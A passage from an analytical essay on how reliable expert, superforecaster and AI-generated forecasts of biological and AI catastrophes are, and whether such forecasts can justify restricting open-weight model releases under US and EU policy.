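The best-documented old forecast came from the office of a US senator. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports answers from 85 of the 132 security specialists approached in late 2004 and early 2005. Two questions asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten.

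| Period | Median | Mean | Range of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 10% | 19.7% | 0 to 89% | No attack |
| Ten years | 20% | 32.6% | 0 to 100% | No attack |

An expert who gave an attack a 20% chance was not necessarily wrong if none happened, because that forecast also implies an 80% chance of no attack. In December 2009, however, a writer at the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid. The next table compares several possible ten-year forecasts with an imaginary sceptic's forecast of 1%.

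| Forecast for ten years | Chance of no attack if the forecast was right | Likelihood ratio favouring the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.04 |
| 20% (the survey's median) | 80% | 1.24 |
| 32.6% (the survey's mean) | 67% | 1.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.98 |
| 97% | 3% | 33 |

The quiet decade is therefore strong evidence against the forecasts of the four respondents who gave 97% or more, but only weak evidence against the typical forecast. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) make the same point about the survey's nuclear attack question in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. In an illustrative calculation, they treat the experts' answers as a starting belief and update it on the absence of attacks, which lowers the average ten-year forecast only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

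The survey's forecasts look worse when all its questions are considered together. It also had questions on nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks, and Booker and colleagues found that none of the attacks it asked about had happened by the time they wrote. (The chemical question covered only terrorists, so the Syrian government's use of sarin doesn't count.) If the four risks were independent and the mean ten-year forecasts were right, the chance of a decade with no attack was 20%, and the chance of two such decades at the same rates was 4%. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent and put the combined ten-year risk at up to 70%. At 70%, the chance of two decades without an attack would be 9%. A sceptic who gave each kind of attack a 1% chance per decade would have put the chance of that outcome at 92%. The outcome was therefore about 10 to 23 times as likely under the sceptic's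 forecast as under the survey's averages, although the respondents never forecast the second decade.

Booker and colleagues judge the experts' predictive ability to be poor and think nearly all of them should have given five-year forecasts below 10%. That is too harsh on individual experts. By the report's own calculation, a forecast of 15% for each five-year period implies a 52% chance of four periods in a row without an attack. The evidence that the group as a whole was too pessimistic is better, because it combines four kinds of attack over 20 years.

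The result is harder to interpret because the question didn't say how many deaths counted as "numerous". The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. An expert who thought that was enough had seen one such attack in the previous four years and might reasonably have answered 50%, while an expert who had hundreds of deaths in mind had seen none. Across all the attack questions, Booker and colleagues found that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. The rest came from differences that the survey didn't record, possibly including different readings of the question.

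The experts' circumstances may also have pushed their estimates up. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, argues that analysts just after the 2001 attacks worked amid self-reinforcing apprehension. Official assessments from that period modelled how an agent would spread but assumed that someone could make it to a high standard. Leitenberg attributes the failure of the best-known terrorist programmes largely to a lack of competent staff and suitable materials, and rated the threat in 2018 as very low, though he had the benefit of hindsight. His main exception is the 2001 letters, which investigators traced to a researcher inside a US biodefence laboratory.

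A Wall Street Journal columnist argued in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote the column in an appendix on how others used Lugar's survey. Lugar had said that the survey was not a scientific poll, but many readers ignored this. One headline gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, although the 70% covered all four kinds of attack. Another writer presented forecasts for the whole world as forecasts for the United States.

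Later forecasts are even harder to evaluate. In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). That condition protects the forecast from refutation, because anyone can say afterwards that the world did act. The Lugar survey has a milder form of this problem, because it was meant to win support for securing weapons and materials. If it succeeded, it reduced the risk its respondents had estimated.

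Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) published another survey of experts in *Science*, titled *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*. They argued that judging the security risks of biological research requires first knowing how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security, an assessment they called "fraught with uncertainty". This reason for surveying experts applies equally to AI models. Gary Ackerman, a co-author, also produced forecasts for 2013 to 2022. Leitenberg counts Ackerman, with Lugar, among those whose surveys contributed to predictions of a mass-casualty attack. No such biological attack followed either set of forecasts. As with the Lugar survey, that outcome is strong evidence only against respondents who were nearly certain of an attack. The community of people who can answer such questions is small, and Ackerman later reviewed Righetti's risk model, so agreement between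 surveys is not independent confirmation.

### The XPT's first 38 results

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

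However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The epidemic example had the same scoring problem, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe scores well until one happens. The rules' success is therefore a poor reason to rely on them for catastrophic risks, but it does show that the tournament's scores are weak evidence of skill in judging such risks.

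The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. This supports using many forecasters on a panel about open-weight models, though averaging does not remove errors they share.

The largest shared error was about AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

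| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these forecasts were scored as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters would get a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But they were not independent, because all four reflect faster progress in language models than people expected. If they are counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by roughly three to one.

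Both groups expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI, where change came quickly, but less accurate about climate technology. These results don't show whether expecting more change or less is better for forecasting biological attacks.

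### Whether accuracy favours the superforecasters' risk estimates

The XPT results weaken the usual case for relying on superforecasters, which is that their accuracy on short-term questions should carry over to questions that nobody can check yet. Superforecasters had no clear advantage over specialists on the XPT's technical questions. The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found that every correlation was close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

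Skill may still carry over, because with only 38 questions, each person's accuracy score contains a lot of luck, which would hide a modest correlation. But the tournament's scores don't support either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones.

Choosing between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts can reverse a policy conclusion. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) uses XPT forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given that it might enable engineered pandemics. The annual extinction risk Clancy derives from the experts' forecasts is 140 times the risk derived from the superforecasters' forecasts. In one version of the model, the experts' figure would make faster science undesirable for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of current welfare. With the superforecasters'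 figure, faster science would be undesirable only for someone who values the future far more highly than that.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and treats the tournament's forecasts as the default unless critics can explain why they should be replaced. This is a reasonable argument for using the XPT when nothing better exists, but a weaker one for choosing one group's forecasts over the other's, especially since the accuracy results came out after Clancy's report.

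The next questions to resolve, in 2030, won't help much with this choice. The median superforecaster gave a 0.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by the end of 2030, and the median expert gave 1.22%. If this doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be only 1.01. Both groups also predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the actual number will barely favour either group.

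### Two errors in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, in both the XPT and the 2025 survey, but overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory trial. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out and leave the overall risk estimates about right.

The errors affect different parts of the estimate, and their sizes are unrelated. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of reaching some capability by a given year, and puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.2% with the capability and 0.2% without it. The overall forecast is 0.30%. Now suppose the true chance of reaching it was 60%, and the forecaster also overestimated how much the capability adds to the risk.

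| | Chance of the capability | Risk with it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 10% | 1.2% | 0.30% |
| True added risk is half as large | 60% | 0.7% | 0.50% |
| True added risk is a tenth as large | 60% | 0.3% | 0.26% |

In both corrected cases, the forecaster underestimated progress and overestimated its effect, but the original forecast was too low in one case and too high in the other. Nobody has measured either error well enough to say which case is more realistic.

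A forecast of large uplift that was wrong for the trial's models might still be right for later ones. If AI keeps improving faster than forecasters expect, their underestimate of its pace will matter more each year, while their overestimate of uplift may shrink or disappear. This matters particularly for open weights, because a model downloaded today will still be available when users have better methods for getting help from it.

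A third source of error is the estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which neither result addresses. The Lugar survey suggests that experts may overestimate how often attacks happen, but it can't show whether they overestimated the number of attempts, the chance of success or both.

### When a few events cause most of the harm

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, has a more basic objection to probability forecasts of this kind. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of whether an epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people leaves out how many it will kill. This omission matters because epidemics are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. It would hardly matter for heights or exam marks, whose extreme values are limited. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*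 (2022) that single-number forecasts of fat-tailed quantities are misleading and that policy should focus on the extremes.

A standard formula for fat tails shows how much a threshold forecast can leave out. Suppose that, among epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, the share with more than x deaths is

(100,000 / x)^α

up to a maximum of 8 billion, the whole world population. A smaller α means a fatter tail. If the annual chance of such an epidemic is exactly 0.3%, the expected number of deaths still depends heavily on α.

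| α | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 300,000 | 900 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 million | 3,400 |
| 0.5 | 28 million | 85,000 |

Two forecasters could therefore correctly agree on 0.3% and still differ by a factor of nearly 100 about the expected harm. The historical record can't determine α because it has the fewest examples of the rare events that matter most. A forecaster could also win tournaments for years by being right about many small questions while being wrong about the most important one.

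Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced superforecasters, replied with Lu and Mellers in *False dichotomy alert* (2022). They say their tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgments, which required questions that would soon have answers, and were never meant to measure extreme risks. They see Tetlock's and Taleb's approaches as complementary, as the two men had said in a joint paper in 2013. Tetlock's programme tries to detect real dangers with few false alarms, while Taleb is willing to accept many false alarms to avoid ruin.

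Their strongest point is that Taleb's approach also relies on probabilities. Society can't take costly precautions against every imaginable catastrophe, so anyone who decides which ones deserve precautions must at least roughly judge how likely each one is. They also concede that nobody knows how much the methods that produce superforecasters would improve judgments about rare, extreme events.

Taleb is right on the narrower point that a forecast for a single threshold doesn't show a decision-maker how fat the tail is beyond it. The 2025 survey's 0.3% would be consistent with any row of the table. This is a reason to ask for more forecasts rather than none. If a panel also estimated the chance of more than 1 million, 10 million and 100 million deaths, its answers would show how fat a tail it expected. The share of the epidemics in the table that kill more than 100 million people is about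 1 in 30,000 when α is 1.5, 1 in 1,000 when it is 1.0 and 1 in 30 when it is 0.5. The XPT included questions about several levels of harm, and its groups disagreed most about the highest ones, which is consistent with Taleb's view that judgment is least reliable at the extremes.

### Getting usable answers about very small probabilities

Raising the threshold means asking for even smaller probabilities, which people find hard to give. Righetti points out that without long observation it is hard to tell an event that happens once in 100 years from one that happens once in 1,000 or 10,000. Those three answers lead to very different policies, but many respondents may think of them all as just "very unlikely".

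In the Lugar survey, 12.3% of the answers to the eight attack questions were between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the range just below and 3.7% in the range just above. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts answered exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, found that people often say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. When the event is a rare attack, such answers can greatly raise the group's average. The survey's report also grouped all answers between zero and 10% together, so readers can't tell an expert who said 9% from one who said 0.01%.

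Changing the response scale can help. Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance*, tested a scale with an enlarged section for chances below 1%, which gives people room to distinguish between small probabilities. Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range and their reasoning as well as a single figure. The range lets experts express uncertainty without resorting to 50%, and the reasoning can show whether they misread the question. Neither step makes an estimate accurate, and a range can be so wide that no outcome would contradict it.

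Ordinary scoring gives forecasters almost no reason to be careful with probabilities this small. If an event doesn't happen, the Brier penalties for forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 differ by about one millionth. A logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It separates the two forecasts clearly if the event occurs, but hardly at all if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is working on methods to improve low-probability forecasts.

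Forecasts of more frequent events earlier in the same chain are much easier to check. Suppose one forecaster expects two serious bioterrorism plots a year to become public and another expects ten, the same fivefold gap as between 0.3% and 1.5%. If three plots come to light in the first year, the likelihood ratio favours the lower forecast by about 24 to one, which is stronger evidence than 190 years without an epidemic would give. However, public counts may be incomplete. For one toxin, Righetti found public records of about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, while some specialists felt strongly that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year. Scoring these forecasts would therefore test how well people predict the number of plots that become public, unless a government agency agreed to check the answers against its own records.

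## Forecasts made by AI systems

Researchers have begun to use AI models to forecast outcomes, such as a catastrophe by 2050, and to estimate individual inputs of risk models, such as the chance that an attacker completes a particular step, both of which used to need a panel of people. Organisers can score an outcome forecast once the date has passed, but they usually can't score an input estimate, because any single attack is consistent with a wide range of underlying success rates, as Lorenz and Fritz note in *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

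### Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute measures forecasting skill with ForecastBench, a set of questions about the probabilities of future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. A program writes the "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast events.

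*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found that superforecasters were modestly ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model tested. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi AI's system, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is little evidence of a difference but doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate.

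The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute compares the two sets of scores using a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which it warns becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the old baseline. Its *Not So Fast* also argues that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although experiments have found that teams beat individuals. Some market questions also need little judgment, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so it may have copied them.

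Good Judgment had already criticised how the institute presents such results in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In the LEAP survey it discusses, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group but left out the full report's explanation that many forecasters thought the milestone would mean little, because the questions favour AI and developers get many attempts.

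Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but its worry about copying has some outside support. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were given. Without the correction, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% level. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their parity on market questions seems to mean that neither clearly improves on the market. Forecasters have no comparable price to start from on a question about an AI-assisted epidemic.

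Results from other contests are mixed. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's summer contest. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on a separate leaderboard. By November, Alexander thought that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind.

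Ordinary questions are a weak test of how well either people or AI models forecast rare catastrophes. But an AI system could forecast hundreds of unrelated rare events in an afternoon, so organisers could check its calibration much sooner than if they waited for epidemics.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the first four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. These models scored highest on an index of general capability, with one model allowed per family. None is a specialised forecasting system like Cassi's, so the parity result doesn't apply to them directly.

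According to the project's web page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches every week, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts. The next table gives the medians from 10 September for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. The last column divides each increase by the number of years since the previous date.

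| Period | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14 points |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 0.28 points |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 0.13 points |

The models thus forecast very little danger in the first year and much greater danger soon afterwards. LEAP's experts, who answered a similar question a few months earlier, gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

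For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median was 6%, the other two must have averaged 6%, and neither can have been below 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore at least three percentage points lower than any other. The median also depends on which models are in the group. If a new model with the same forecast as Opus 5 replaced any of the other three, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%, even if nothing in the world had changed.

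AIRO also covers human-caused epidemics, but its forecasts are not directly comparable with those of the human panels. They cover cumulative harm rather than harm from a single epidemic. AIRO's threshold of 100,000 deaths can also be met by $220 billion in damage, whereas the panel that forecast the laboratory trial used a figure of $1 trillion. AIRO's biological forecasts could therefore be higher than the human ones even if the models and the people would give the same answers to identical questions.

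The models also forecast how the risk depends on AI progress. Their median forecast for the best score on the capability index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. As with the virology question in the 2025 survey, the increase reflects everything a model associates with faster progress, which could come from open or closed models.

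AIRO's launch paper adds preliminary forecasts that assume particular policies. A weekly automated run could also easily include extra forecasts to separate the effect of closed weights from the effects of the other safeguards that the institute combined with them in the 2025 survey.

### Simulated experts in a risk model

Murray and colleagues created the simulated experts for SaferAI's cyber risk models by writing five profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and prompting a language model to answer as each one. The model first works out what an AI that could solve a given benchmark task could do in practice. It then proposes a range, checks it for overconfidence and underconfidence, and gives a final estimate. The team averages the five estimates.

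Murray and colleagues found that on the ransomware model, which both kinds of panel completed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the risk model's four kinds of factor are quantities, and if all three were 54% lower, total risk would be about a tenth as large. That could explain why the two panels' estimates of added risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Such low estimates of quantities would be a serious weakness in a biological model, where the rate of attempts is the input with the least data.

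Some simulated answers were also inconsistent, implying less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task even though the prompt said it could solve all the easier ones too. In two of the nine risk models, the estimated risk was lower with AI than in the no-AI baseline. The simulated experts' reasons were that current tools would mislead or hinder attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same.

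Lorenz and Fritz tested the method more widely, with newer prompts and several models. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report.) In one test, simulated panels predicted how often an AI system would succeed at a set of security tasks, given other systems' results. The two leading models had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average. In another test, two human panels estimating the same probabilities differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5.0. Agreement was worse for counts and for distant dates. When they repeated a study on melting ice sheets, GPT-5.1's and Opus 4.1's medians for the year 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

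The clearest advantage of a simulated panel is that organisers can rerun it. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and organisers can rarely reconvene the experts. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the ice-sheet briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. They also found an ambiguity in a ransomware question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment when one is made, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product, $165,000. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Organisers could use simulated panels to find confusing questions before they pay people to answer them. A trial run might have exposed the problem with LEAP's question about scenarios.

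### Shared training and borrowed opinions

Giving one model five expert profiles does not produce five independent experts. Lorenz and Fritz found that forecasts differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between profiles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same profile. After a round of feedback, the difference between profiles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. A panel of different models is therefore better than a panel of profiles on one model.

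Different models have a lot in common too. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, using wording from a survey of AI researchers.

| | 241 AI models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
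| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' close agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. They were probably trained on the same published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Newer models agreed even more closely than older ones. AIRO's models can also look up human forecasts on the web, so any agreement with LEAP is not independent confirmation. Developers could test whether a model relies on published estimates by withholding them from its training and searches, then asking the same questions.

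A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a larger panel. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation r, the average of n forecasts is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0.5, AIRO's four models are worth 1.6 independent forecasters, and Kauk's 241 are worth only two. Nobody knows the true value of r for catastrophe forecasts, because calculating it requires outcomes.

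In Kauk's study, the same model often gave different answers to the same question. On a reliability scale where 1 means that repeated answers always rank the models in the same way, single answers scored 0.54 and averages of five scored 0.85. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. AIRO uses only the most capable models, so its figures may be higher than a broader panel's. More capable models may be better informed, but Kauk's results can't show whether they are.

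On average, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers, and malicious use in almost none. If AIRO's models would give similar answers, little of its 6% forecast reflects the attacks that dominate the debate about open weights.

### Conditional questions and developers' interests

Decisions about open weights require conditional forecasts, on which AI forecasters have their weakest record. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers told Alexander that the models had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and they are working on a new benchmark. They are also testing causal forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*. An experimenter can reload a saved position in the game, change one decision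 and see what follows, which is impossible with a real model release.

AI forecasters, like people, also tend to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with $1 million prizes, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. The same error would directly affect a release forecast, which depends on how soon rivals will catch up and what the published model will be able to do with later tools.

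OpenAI and Anthropic, which developed AIRO's models, also have a financial interest in the answers. They earn money from hosted models and compete with free ones, so they could benefit from a high estimate of the risk from open weights or a low estimate of the risk from AI in general. There is no evidence that either company trained its models to favour such answers. AIRO's forecasts also suggest that the developer alone doesn't determine the answer, since Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and its Fable 5.1 gave at least 4.5%.

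Kauk found no difference between the answers of open-weight and closed models, though Chinese developers' models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones. But the question was about extinction, and developers of closed models have no obvious reason to prefer a higher estimate than developers of open models do. A better test would be to ask both kinds of model how much the release of a specific open-weight model would add to the risk of an epidemic. If closed models consistently gave higher answers, the comparison couldn't show which group was biased, but organisers would have good reason to publish the two groups' forecasts separately.

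## Whether expert forecasts can justify restricting open weights

Whether forecasts by people or AI models justify government restrictions depends on the burden of proof, meaning who must produce evidence before a developer publishes a model or a government stops it, and how strong that evidence must be. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence on open-weight models was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In practice, this put the burden on people who wanted restrictions, because developers could keep publishing while the government looked for evidence.

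### US policy since 2024

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if a model crossed one. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls quantifying the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. It therefore proposes watching leading indicators, such as what the best closed models can do, since open models tend to catch up after a lag. Companies and advocacy groups that sent NTIA estimates of this lag mostly put it at six months to a year and a half. Recent measurements put it at about four to six months on general ability, so the warning time has shrunk.

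The first federal rule on model weights kept the same default. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open weights because it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. In May it began to withdraw the whole rule. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists support for open-source AI among the government's aims.

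President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing such a model with other partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for publishing or releasing a model. The United States now has an official threshold, but it is secret, concerns cyberattacks rather than biology, and depends on a test score rather than a forecast of harm.

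Open models seem to fall outside even this voluntary review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy as its sources for the exemption. On the same day, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they might include open models later. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

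Some members of Congress want more American open models, while others want the government to have the power to stop dangerous releases. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. Its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department able to block a model. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before any release of an advanced model, which would presumably include publishing its weights. Another, the draft SAFE AI Act, would delay most of its measures for 18 months. At the recent pace, open models would by then have matched today's best closed ones.

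Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Several of them, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, also develop open models. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the audits themselves.

### Forecasts in the European code

The European Union has gone further in writing forecasts into its rules. Its AI Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not those that pose a "systemic risk", a category that includes by default any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under its safety chapter, a company gathers information about each risk from sources such as past incidents, expert interviews or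 panels, and forecasts of general trends, then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

The Code requires a company to define its risk tiers, the levels at which it must do more, by what the model can do. Adding risk estimates to the definition is optional. A forecast can therefore lead a European developer to test for a capability or set a tier lower, but the test result determines whether the model has reached that tier.

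The Act also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to restrict a model could stop an open release before it happens. A recall would do little about copies people have already downloaded, so it is much more useful against hosted models.

### The case that the numbers are too unreliable

The best-known argument against using such numbers is a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three grounds for trusting a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from a tested theory of how asteroids move, even with few past strikes to count. Where neither exists, people may still trust a forecaster who has often been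 right about similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor find no reference class, tested theory or usable track record for human extinction caused by AI, so they conclude that forecasts of it are personal judgments expressed as numbers.

They also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, especially if the burdens fall unevenly. One of their examples is a restriction on open models. A startup that loses a cheap model because others guess it might be dangerous can fairly ask why it should bear the cost.

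The critique was aimed at forecasts of extinction, and an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a less extreme case. There is a reference class, though a poor one. Righetti's estimate of expected attempts was ten times as high when it compared attackers with presidential assassins as when it counted past plotters. The theory is a chain of steps, and trials have tested only the part about beginners' laboratory skills, where forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The track record is mostly years without an attack, which are weak evidence for choosing between a low forecast and a moderate one. The main forecasting studies have published no separate estimate of how much open weights add to the risk. The critique therefore still largely applies to the estimate needed to justify a ban.

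Unreliable forecasts can still settle some decisions. In the panel that forecast the laboratory trial, the middle half of the baseline estimates put the probability of an epidemic between 0.005% and 1% a year. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, that is between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save between 2.5 and 500 lives a year, worth $25 million to $5 billion at $10 million per life. On these figures, all of those forecasters should support the safeguard if it costs $10 million a year, and none should if it costs $10 billion. Their 200-fold disagreement matters only if the safeguard costs between $25 million and $5 billion a year.

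Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they favour policies that make sense under a wide range of estimates. Many defences against epidemics, such as better disease surveillance, would be worth having even if AI added nothing to the danger. Publishing a powerful model is a harder case because the weights are either public or not, so no option suits everyone with only minor drawbacks.

### Deciding without a number

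A common reply to the critique is that officials who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion a year in benefits but might make an epidemic costing $1 trillion more likely. Whether to permit the release then depends on whether it raises the annual chance of the epidemic by more or less than 0.1 percentage points. An official who permits it without giving a figure has still assumed that the increase is smaller than that, and nobody can examine the reasons for the assumption.

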